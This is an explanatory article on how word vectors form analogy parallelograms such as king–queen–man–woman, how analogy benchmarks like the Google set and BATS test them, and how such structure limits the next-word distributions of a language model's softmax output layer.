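# Parallelogram structure in word embeddings and what it prevents language models from outputting

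## Word vectors and the output layer of a language model

In the incomplete sentence "After debating whether to bow to the woman or the king first ...", the next word should be *king* or *woman*, and *queen* and *man* should be much less likely. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It can fail here because it scores all words against a single list of numbers, and a list that gives *king* and *woman* high scores tends to give *queen* or *man* a high score too.

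The example is the opening illustration in Chang and McCallum (2022), *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) gives *king* a probability of 0.70, *queen* 0.15, *woman* 0.05 and *man* 0.02. *Queen* ranks second although no queen appears in the sentence.

Language models represent words as points in a high-dimensional space, and training often places *king*, *queen*, *woman* and *man* near the corners of a parallelogram. This arrangement prevents a model of any size from outputting some next-word distributions. The restriction arises in the last step of the model's computation.

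### Tokens and word vectors

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Most English words are one token each. Other languages are split into smaller pieces. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German title of an Einstein paper, in which 12 words make 27 tokens. Short, common words like *king* and *woman* are normally single tokens, so the distinction between words and tokens rarely matters for them.

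Given a text, the model returns each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", *all* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, learned from text, that represents a word or token. The usual way to compare two vectors starts with their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (2, 1)·(3, 4) = 6 + 4 = 10. The dot product is large when both vectors have large numbers in the same places, but it also grows with the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right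 angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compute cosines between word vectors whose entries are the number of times *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near the word in Wikipedia. The counts are (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*. The cosine is 0.996 between *information* and *digital* and 0.018 between *information* and *cherry*. Learned embeddings are harder to interpret because their entries can be negative and a single entry usually has no clear meaning.

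### One prediction, step by step

*Transformers*, a chapter of the same textbook, follows a prediction through the type of neural network that most current language models use. The text "Thanks for all the" first becomes a list of token numbers, say 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number selects a row from a table with one row per token, and that row is the token's input embedding. The network's layers then transform these vectors, mixing in information about the tokens' positions and the earlier text. The last layer's output at the last position is the hidden state, h. The model's computations on the text can affect the next token only through this vector.

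The output layer has a table of its own, again with one row per token. Such a row is the token's output embedding, w. The dot product h·w is the token's logit, its score before normalisation. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

P(token) = exp(h·w for that token) / (sum of exp(h·w) over all tokens)

Some models, such as BERT, also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. GPT-2 has no bias, and Chang and McCallum leave it out of their theory.

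Here is the calculation for a toy model with three tokens and the hidden state h = (2, 1).

| Token | Output embedding w | Logit h·w | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| *the* | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| *of* | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit of *all* is 1 higher than that of *the*, so *all* is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. This ratio would be the same if the two logits were 102 and 101.

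Adding the same vector c to every output embedding therefore changes no probability, whatever the hidden state h. Each logit becomes h·(w + c) = h·w + h·c, and h·c is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the division. With c = (1, 1), the three embeddings above become (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the logits become 5, 4 and 3, but the probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output embeddings affect the probabilities only through their positions relative to one another.

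### Dependence and rank

The toy model's output embeddings lie on a straight line, with *the* halfway between the other two. As an equation,

all + of − 2·the = (1, 0) + (−1, 2) − (0, 2) = 0.

Vectors are linearly dependent when some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The dependence is affine if the weights also add up to zero, as 1, 1 and −2 do. The logits satisfy the same equation for any hidden state h (here 2 + 0 − 2·1 = 0). When the dependence is affine, the logarithms of the probabilities satisfy it too. In the table, the probability of *all* times that of *of* is about 0.060, which equals the square of the probability of *the*. A different h would change all three probabilities, but this equality would still hold.

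A linear dependence that is not affine does not restrict the probabilities. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are linearly dependent because the first plus the second minus the third is zero, but the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. Adding a vector c to all three therefore changes the sum from zero to c, so the dependence no longer holds. Since this shift changes no probability, the dependence cannot have been restricting the probabilities. An affine dependence has weights that add up to zero, so it holds after any shift. The parallelogram king + woman − queen − man = 0 is affine because its weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

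Rank measures dependence in a whole table of numbers. It is the largest number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. In the toy model, the hidden states (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 2) produce these rows of logits:

| Hidden state | *all* | *the* | *of* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

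The third row is the sum of the first two, so the table has rank 2. More contexts would add rows but never raise the rank. Godey and Artzi (2026) state the general rule in *Lost in Backpropagation*. If each hidden state has D numbers, the table of logits for all contexts is the product of a table with D columns and a table with D rows, so its rank is at most D. The resulting limit on a model's distributions is called the softmax bottleneck.

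In real models, D is far smaller than the vocabulary. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines seven open models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose internal vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Vocabularies have grown. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 (2023), about 152,000 for Qwen2.5 (2024) and 201,088 for gpt-oss (August 2025). gpt-oss-20b therefore has at least 37 tokens for every number in its hidden state. Even the models that Godey and Artzi trained with a deliberately compact vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers have 12 tokens per number.

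### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

Training adjusts the embeddings and the layers between them to give high probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With the toy probabilities, the loss is 0.41 if the next token is *all*, 1.41 if it is *the* and 2.41 if it is *of*.

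Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose the toy model makes the same prediction at three positions and the actual tokens are *all*, *all* and *the*. The average loss is 0.74 and the perplexity is 2.1, about the same as for a model guessing between two equally likely words. A model that gave equal probability to each of the three tokens in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of 3.

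In the jester example, suppose that half of all such sentences continue with *king* and half with *woman*. A model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2 on them, while the illustrated GPT-2 probabilities, 0.70 and 0.05, give a perplexity of 5.3. But perplexity averages over every position in a text, so if one position in a thousand were like the jester's, this error would raise the overall perplexity by about 0.1 percent. Perplexity can therefore change very little even when a model predicts badly in the few places where two unlike words are both right.

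### One table or two

The terms "input embedding" and "output embedding" are from *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016), which works out how training changes each table. At every step, the output embedding of the correct token moves towards the hidden state, and the output embeddings of all other tokens move away from it, each in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. In the recurrent networks the paper studied (an older design that processes text one word at a time), the same step changes only the current word's row of the input table. A rare word's input embedding is therefore updated rarely, while its output embedding is updated at every step.

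Press and Wolf also tested using a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying. This shrank their larger model from 66 million to 51 million parameters and lowered its perplexity on a standard test text from 78.4 to 74.3. *Transformers* still describes tying as more common, which is probably out of date for large models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share one table, while those with 8 billion or more have two. It also lists Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as keeping the tables separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) counts Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that share one table.

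A shared table resembles an output table more than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables, by fitting the linear map that best aligned each pair of tables. After mapping, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the other version's output table and 0.525 with its input table. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, showed the same pattern, with 0.637 for the output table and 0.507 for the input table.

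Only the output embeddings matter for the jester's sentence, because no others appear in the formula for the logits. Much of what researchers know about parallelograms comes from the input vectors of word2vec, the 2013 program that made word vectors popular. Word2vec also learns an input and an output vector for each word, but it normally returns only the input vectors. The choice hardly matters there, since Press and Wolf found that mostly the same words are close together in both sets of vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.77. In their small recurrent language model, the correlation was 0.13. A parallelogram among word2vec's vectors is therefore weak evidence, on its own, for one in the output layer of a language model.

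## The analogy parallelogram and how it is tested

In vector terms, "man is to king as woman is to queen" is a claim about offsets. The offset from *man* to *king* is king − man, the step that leads from one point to the other. The claim is that the same step leads from *woman* to *queen*:

king − man = queen − woman

Rearranging this equation gives king + woman = queen + man. Halving both sides shows that the midpoint between *king* and *woman* is also the midpoint between *queen* and *man*, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. *King* and *woman* are at opposite corners and form a diagonal pair, as do *queen* and *man*. *King* and *queen* are adjacent and form an edge pair. The equation also gives queen − king = woman − man, so the same parallelogram contains a step from male to female as well as one from commoner to monarch.

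Real vectors miss the equation by some amount. The residual is the vector

ε = king − man + woman − queen,

which is zero only if the parallelogram is exact.

### A model of human analogy

The parallelogram began as a theory of how people reason. *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) used a map of 30 mammals made by the psychologist Nancy Henley. Henley had asked people to rate the difference between pairs of animals from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances between them fitted the ratings. The dimensions corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness.

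In the model, the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point C + B − A, which completes the parallelogram. There may be no animal at that point, so people choose from the answers they are given. They are less likely to choose an answer the further it is from the ideal point.

Thirty-five students solved 30 such problems, for example choosing chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep to complete "rat is to pig as goat is to what?". Their first choice was the animal closest to the ideal point 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A second experiment used pairs of analogies with nearly the same ideal point, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?". If only the ideal point matters, students should give the same answers to both. They mostly did, although the differences were somewhat larger than chance would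 explain. In the third experiment, students learned about three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, only by solving analogies that contained them. Their ratings of how much these animals differed from real ones correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances on the map.

Thirty mammals are a small and tidy domain, and choosing from four answers is easier than thinking of one. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) found that when people complete analogies freely, simple rules based on the similarity of individual words often predict their answers better than the parallelogram does. Liu, Marjieh and Zhu (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same problems to language models. Raters judged the models' answers better than people's, and the models' answers also fitted parallelograms more closely. The parallelogram may therefore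 describe good analogies better than the ones people usually produce.

### How skip-gram learns its vectors

Word2vec learns from plain text, without human ratings. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its two training methods. CBOW (continuous bag of words) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

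For each word in the text, skip-gram picks a random number between 1 and a maximum, which was 10 in the paper's experiments, and predicts that many words on either side. Since the number is often small, it predicts close neighbours more often than distant ones. It computes each neighbour's probability as a language model's output layer does, but with the word's input vector v in place of the hidden state. A language model computes a new hidden state for every text, whereas skip-gram has only one v per word and uses it to predict all of that word's neighbours, wherever the word appears.

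The softmax needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, which is slow to compute when there are a million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the softmax with negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws between 2 and 20 random words, depending on the size of the text. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product of the real pair and lower the dot products with the random words. The program draws common words more often than rare ones, but less than in proportion to their frequency. A word that is 10,000 times as frequent as another is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn.

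The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, because a word like *the* appears near nearly every noun. With the usual setting, it discards about 97 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1 percent of the text, and keeps every occurrence of a word that makes up less than one in 100,000 words.

This kind of training should give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. It uses no analogies and no information about what a king or a capital city is.

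### The 2013 results

The first parallelograms in learned word vectors came from a recurrent language model. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that the closest word to king − man + woman was *queen*. They tested the method on 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" These questions are now known as the MSR set, after Microsoft Research.

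The first word2vec paper added a larger collection, the Google set, with both grammatical ("syntactic") and factual ("semantic") questions. In it Mikolov and colleagues compared four kinds of vectors, each with 640 numbers per word and trained on the same text:

| Source of the vectors | Google set, semantic | Google set, syntactic | MSR set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | 9% | 36% | 35% |
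| Feedforward language model | 23% | 53% | 47% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% | 56% |

Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 numbers, trained on 6 billion words, reached 65.6 percent on the whole Google set. This is a high score, because an answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected word, and the vocabulary can contain up to a million words. The wrong answers are often close. Given *big* and *bigger*, one skip-gram model completed *small* with *larger*. Given *copper* and *Cu*, it completed *uranium* with *plutonium*.

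The same paper reports that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. One would expect this if each pair's offset were a shared step plus noise specific to the two words.

The second word2vec paper extended the test to multi-word names. The offset from *Montreal* to *Montreal Canadiens*, an ice hockey team, should also lead from *Toronto* to *Toronto Maple Leafs*. On 3,218 such questions, Mikolov and colleagues' best model scored 72 percent after training on 33 billion words and 66 percent after training on 6 billion.

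### Rules for choosing the answer

The 2013 papers mostly used what is now called the additive rule to choose answers. The rule computes the target vector king − man + woman, excludes those three words, and returns the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the target.

Suppose a vocabulary has five words in two dimensions, with man = (2, 1), woman = (1, 2), king = (5, 4), queen = (1, 4) and castle = (5, 1). The target is king − man + woman = (5, 4) − (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 5).

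| Word | Vector | Cosine with (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| *woman* | (1, 2) | 0.978 |
| *king* | (5, 4) | 0.976 |
| *queen* | (1, 4) | 0.909 |
| *man* | (2, 1) | 0.908 |
| *castle* | (5, 1) | 0.766 |

*Woman* and *king* are both closer to the target than *queen* is, but the rule excludes them because they appear in the question. It returns *queen*, which counts as correct. Critics of the test have emphasized this step because, with real vectors too, the word closest to the target is often one from the question.

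Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the rule has a simpler description. Programs normally scale every vector to length 1 first. The dot product of a candidate x with the target is x·king − x·man + x·woman, and for vectors of length 1 these dot products are cosines. The target's own length is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change their order. The additive rule therefore picks the word with the highest value of

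cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman).

The test searches for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. *Queen* would fit even if the four words formed no parallelogram.

One large cosine can outweigh the other two. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the additive rule returns *Mosul*, another Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. These are the cosines for vectors that Levy and Goldberg built directly from counts of neighbouring words:

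| Candidate | *England* | *London* | *Baghdad* | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is more like *England* than *Mosul* is, since both are countries, but the difference is tiny next to the cosines with *Baghdad*. Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule gives such small differences more weight by multiplying and dividing instead of adding and subtracting:

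cos(x, England) · cos(x, Baghdad) / (cos(x, London) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. *Iraq* scores highest under this rule. Word2vec's vectors lead to the same mistake, and the multiplicative rule corrects it too.

Levy and Goldberg also tested a rule that uses direction alone. It picks the word x for which the offset x − king is most nearly parallel to woman − man, however long the offset is and wherever x lies. The three rules gave very different results with the same skip-gram vectors, which had 600 numbers per word and came from the English Wikipedia:

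| Rule | Google set | MSR set |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.7% | 54.0% |
| Multiplicative | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| Direction only | 14.5% | 9.3% |

### The Google set and BATS

The Google set has 19,544 questions, 8,869 of them semantic and 10,675 syntactic. Its makers wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations, and each question combines two pairs from the same list. For instance, 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. Five relations are semantic: capitals of well-known countries, capitals of all countries, currencies, cities and states, and male–female pairs such as *brother* and *sister*. The other nine are syntactic, such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives.

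The average score on such a set depends heavily on its mix of relations. With the multiplicative rule, Levy and Goldberg got 90.5 percent right for well-known capitals, 86.1 percent for comparatives and 76.5 percent for male–female pairs, but only 24.3 percent for adverbs formed from adjectives and 14.6 percent for currencies. The two lists of capitals make up 56.72 percent of the semantic questions, as Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) point out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*.

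Their alternative is BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. It covers 40 relations, ten in each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation and 99,200 questions by their count. It accepts more than one answer when several are right, such as *mammal* or *canine* for *dog*. Even so, GloVe, a 2014 program that fits word vectors to counts of neighbouring words, scored only 28.5 percent on BATS, compared with 80.4 percent on the Google set.

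Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, give results for skip-gram vectors by type:

| Type of relation in BATS | Examples | Additive rule | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | *student*–*students*, *strong*–*stronger* | 61.0% | 14.9% |
| Knowledge of the world | *Athens*–*Greece*, *actor*–*actress* | 26.5% | 12.4% |
| Word formation | *able*–*unable*, *argue*–*argument* | 11.2% | 0.8% |
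| Word meaning | *sofa*–*couch*, *up*–*down* | 9.1% | 0.8% |

The famous example of *king* and *queen* belongs to the male–female relation, which BATS classifies as knowledge of the world. Gladkova and colleagues tested vectors built from word counts and found that accuracy varied widely between relations. On male–female pairs it never rose above 25 percent, however many neighbouring words they counted. It reached 79 percent on capitals and stayed at 0 on pairs of animals and their shelters, such as *fox* and *den*.

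Vectors can encode a relation even when they score low, because the offset from one example pair may not reveal it. Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier on example pairs to recognise the kind of word that could be an answer, such as a noun ending in *-ment*, and combined its output with similarity to the question word. This raised skip-gram's accuracy on word formation from 11.2 to 45.6 percent.

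### Three different claims

People who call *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* a parallelogram may mean that the four points form an exact one, that the two offsets are roughly parallel, or just that *queen* is the nearest word left once the question words are gone. The toy vocabulary shows how far apart these claims are. Suppose that *queen* moves while the other four words stay where they are:

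| Position of *queen* | Offset from *woman* | Angle to the offset (3, 3) from *man* to *king* | Residual ε | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | (3, 3) | 0° | (0, 0) | 1.000 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 0° | (2, 2) | 0.996 |
| (1, 4) | (0, 2) | 45° | (3, 1) | 0.909 |

Only the first row is a parallelogram. In the second, the offsets are parallel, but one is three times as long as the other. In the third, the example worked above, they are not even roughly parallel. The additive rule returns *queen* in every row because its only competitor is *castle*, at 0.766. A real vocabulary has far more competitors, so lucky successes are rarer, but the test still records only which word came first, not the size of ε.

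The direction-only rule can score poorly even if real offsets point in the same direction, because some of the hundreds of thousands of words in the vocabulary will lie in the right direction from *king* by accident. Levy and Goldberg expect the rule to find words for female things that have nothing to do with royalty. When the task was to rank a short list of related word pairs instead of searching the vocabulary, direction alone scored 44.8 percent and the additive rule 38.5 percent. So offsets carry information about relations, but the high scores on the Google set depend a good deal on the answer being close to the question words.

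Even careful recent work can test a different claim from the one it describes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as how often analogy parallelograms are "approximately satisfied", but it measures how often the right word is the nearest to the target, this time by straight-line distance. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) instead introduces two measures of the offsets themselves, so that a result about direction no longer depends on which words are nearby.

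A correct answer on the nearest-word test does not imply the affine dependence that restricts the probabilities from a language model's output layer. Only an exact parallelogram does, and exact parallelograms probably do not occur in practice. According to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), they would require strong independence conditions in the statistics of the text, so some residual is to be expected even from well-trained vectors.

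## How well real word vectors fit the parallelogram

If the vectors for "man is to woman as king is to queen" formed an exact parallelogram, king − man + woman would equal the vector for *queen*. With real vectors, the word closest to this target is usually *king*. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, applied the additive rule to the Google analogy set with skip-gram vectors and kept every word as a candidate, including those in the question. The word nearest the target was the start word (*king* in this example) in 93 percent of cases and the word in *woman*'s position in another 5 percent.

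### Keeping the question words

Most programs avoid this by never returning any of the three words in the question. This fits the traditional definition of an analogy, in which all four terms differ, and Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out those words. But the test is meant to show how the vectors are arranged, and a rule added to the program cannot show that.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, measured the effect with GloVe vectors, and Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, measured it with word2vec vectors trained on Google News:

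| Source | Vectors | Test set and rule | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 numbers per word | Google set, additive | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers per word | Google set, additive | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers per word | MSR set, additive | 61.6% | 11.9% |
| Nissim and colleagues | Word2vec | Google set, additive | 74% | 21% |
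| Nissim and colleagues | Word2vec | Google set, multiplicative | 75% | 47% |

Excluding an analogy's three given words from the possible answers can reverse which vectors score higher. GloVe's longer vectors score higher than its shorter ones under this usual rule, but lower when all words are allowed as answers.

A little algebra shows what it takes for *queen* to beat *king*. Let o = woman − man be the offset from the example pair and p = queen − king the offset that leads to the answer. The target is king + o. *Queen* is closer to it than *king* is when (king + o)·(queen − king) > 0, that is, when king·p + o·p > 0. If all word vectors have length 1, king·p equals −|p|²/2, so the condition becomes

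o·p > |p|²/2.

For two offsets of the same length, this means a cosine above 0.5, or an angle below 60 degrees.

Schluter suggests that the start word is the nearest word to the predicted point because the two words of the example pair are so close together that their difference is almost zero. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar checked this with the Google News vectors in *Analogies minus analogy test* and found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The start word is nearest because the offsets' directions differ too much from pair to pair, not because the offsets are too short.

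These results rule out exact parallelograms for most of the questions, but not roughly parallel offsets. Two offsets 65 degrees apart would fail the unrestricted test and still be far more alike than two random directions in a 300-dimensional space. The claim that *queen* is the nearest remaining word also stands, but it is a much weaker claim than the equation suggests.

### Doctors, nurses and homemakers

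The exclusion matters most when the right answer might be one of the question words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used analogies as evidence that word vectors contain gender stereotypes. People answering its questionnaire had to separate stereotyped analogies, such as "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman", from appropriate ones, such as the one with *king* and *queen*.

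Nissim and colleagues reran the best-known queries with the additive rule:

| Query | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The usual program cannot return *doctor*, so it is unfair to call the vectors biased because it returns another word. The 2016 paper also used its own formula, which searches for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to that between *he* and *she*. Nissim and colleagues still got *nurse* from this formula after lifting the restrictions. But the formula scores any word paired with itself at zero, so *doctor* could hardly have ranked first there either.

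The unrestricted answers do not show that the vectors are unbiased, though. The same rule completes "man is to king as woman is to what?" with *king*, which does not mean that the vectors treat kings as equally male and female. An answer of *doctor* mostly reflects the rule's tendency to return a word from the question. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases and point to other methods that detect them, but they object to using analogies as evidence.

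Nissim and colleagues also object to how researchers choose which analogies to publish. In a 2019 paper on bias, Manzini and colleagues reported *warzone* as an answer to "christian is to familial as muslim is to what?". When Nissim and colleagues repeated the query, *warzone* ranked 7,172nd on average. In an earlier version of the same paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked their questions in reverse and still found examples that seemed to confirm the expected bias.

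This dispute concerns the nearest-word claim. Neither list of answers shows whether the offset from *man* to *woman* is roughly parallel to the one from *doctor* to *nurse*.

### Correct answers without the offset

Even with the question words excluded as possible answers, the offset may contribute little to a correct answer. Linzen tested a rule that ignores the example pair and returns the start word's nearest neighbour. It got 70 percent of plurals right, because the closest word to a singular noun is often its plural. A rule that subtracted the offset instead of adding it still got 45 percent of plurals right.

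With vectors trained on five neighbouring words on either side, the additive rule scored 60 percent overall, compared with about 24 percent for the nearest-neighbour rule and about 31 percent for a rule that added *woman* to *king* without subtracting *man*. Consistent offsets should work equally well in both directions, but when Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent for well-known capitals and from 69 to 17 percent for American cities and their states.

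However, the additive rule beat these baselines in every category. With vectors trained on a context of only two words on either side, it scored 53 percent, more than 40 points above them, so most of its success there depended on the offset. Linzen's results are therefore stronger evidence against the test than against parallel offsets.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on similarity in BATS. The farther the answer was from the start word, the less often the additive rule found it. This helps to explain why accuracy differs so much between types of relation. Fournier and colleagues give these scores on BATS:

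| Type of relation | Word2vec, question words excluded | Word2vec, allowed | GloVe, excluded | GloVe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 64.5% | 22.4% |
| Word formation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Knowledge of the world | 19.8% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 12.2% |
| Word meaning | 6.3% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

The vectors for inflected forms of a word tend to be close together, while *happy* and *happiness* appear in different kinds of sentence. Word2vec's score on world knowledge does not fall when words from the question are allowed as answers, probably because some of them are correct. For example, excluding question words rules out the correct answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", which is *white*.

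One example from Rogers and colleagues does count against parallel offsets. They used each of ten pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*, to complete an analogy for *marry*. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave *remarry*. The other nine gave *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same in all ten questions, so the offsets of the example pairs must differ. The margins were small, however. With *adjust* and *readjust*, for example, the winning word had a cosine of 0.59 with the target and *remarry* had 0.55.

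### Measuring the offsets directly

Schluter has a more basic objection. Training places words with similar neighbours close together, which should produce one cluster of nationalities and another of languages. It doesn't require *Dane* to have the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* has to *French*. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity within the cluster unchanged, but the analogies would no longer hold.

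Clustering can also make offsets look parallel. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to Beijing. Schluter therefore distrusts the familiar two-dimensional plots that show parallel lines between countries and capitals, since two separate clusters are enough to produce such lines.

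Fournier and colleagues designed their measures to separate these effects. For each BATS relation, they computed the cosine between every two offsets. They then shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing, and computed the cosines again. Their "pairing consistency score" is the probability that a cosine drawn from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from the shuffled pairs. Chance is 0.5. These are the results for word2vec:

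| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Knowledge of the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Pairs of random words had a mean cosine of zero, so the offsets for inflection are clearly related. Shuffling the pairs removes most of that relation. World knowledge has the second-highest cosine, but shuffled pairs have nearly as high a cosine, so most of that similarity comes from clusters.

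Schluter's conclusion that analogies in word vectors arise more or less by chance is too strong, given the scores for inflection and word formation. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts these regularities as genuine but calls the standard test "not a useful measure to begin with".

The two methods can also rank sets of vectors differently. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a hand-built database of facts, got 36.0 percent of inflection questions right, compared with word2vec's 68.6 percent, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924. GPT-2's token vectors had the lowest consistency of the six sets tested on every type except word formation.

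### Relations that cannot form parallelograms

Some relations would fail in any set of vectors. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that *impossible* is the opposite of *possible* and *possible* is the opposite of *impossible*. A single offset for "opposite" would require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible,

which is true only if the two words have the same vector. The argument applies to any relation that works in both directions, including synonymy. This is one reason why the mean cosine for word meaning is so close to zero.

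Relations in which several words share a partner have a similar problem. If the offset from a city to its state were always the same, Chicago − Illinois would equal Peoria − Illinois, so *Chicago* and *Peoria* would have the same vector. Linzen suggests that this is why accuracy on American cities fell so far in the reversed test. Cities in the same state can't fit the parallelogram exactly if their vectors differ, but their offsets can still be roughly parallel if their vectors are close.

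### Human judgements

If people judge analogies using the parallelogram model, the order in which they see two word pairs should not affect how similar they find the relations, because the angle between two offsets is the same whichever comes first. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths collected about 50 ratings in each order for each of 500 comparisons. The order made a statistically significant difference in 75 of them, when chance would produce about 25.

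People rated the analogy 4.76 out of 7 on average when "angry is to smile" came before "exhausted is to run", but only 2.36 when the order was reversed. Peterson and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing more than one possible relation in a word pair. Someone who sees *angry* and *smile* first may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, which also works for *exhausted* and *run*. If they see *exhausted* and *run* first, they may think that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry.

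They also tested the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third cannot be far from each other. "Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" is a good analogy, and so is "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole", but "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole" is not. Nine of twelve such triads broke the rule by a statistically reliable margin.

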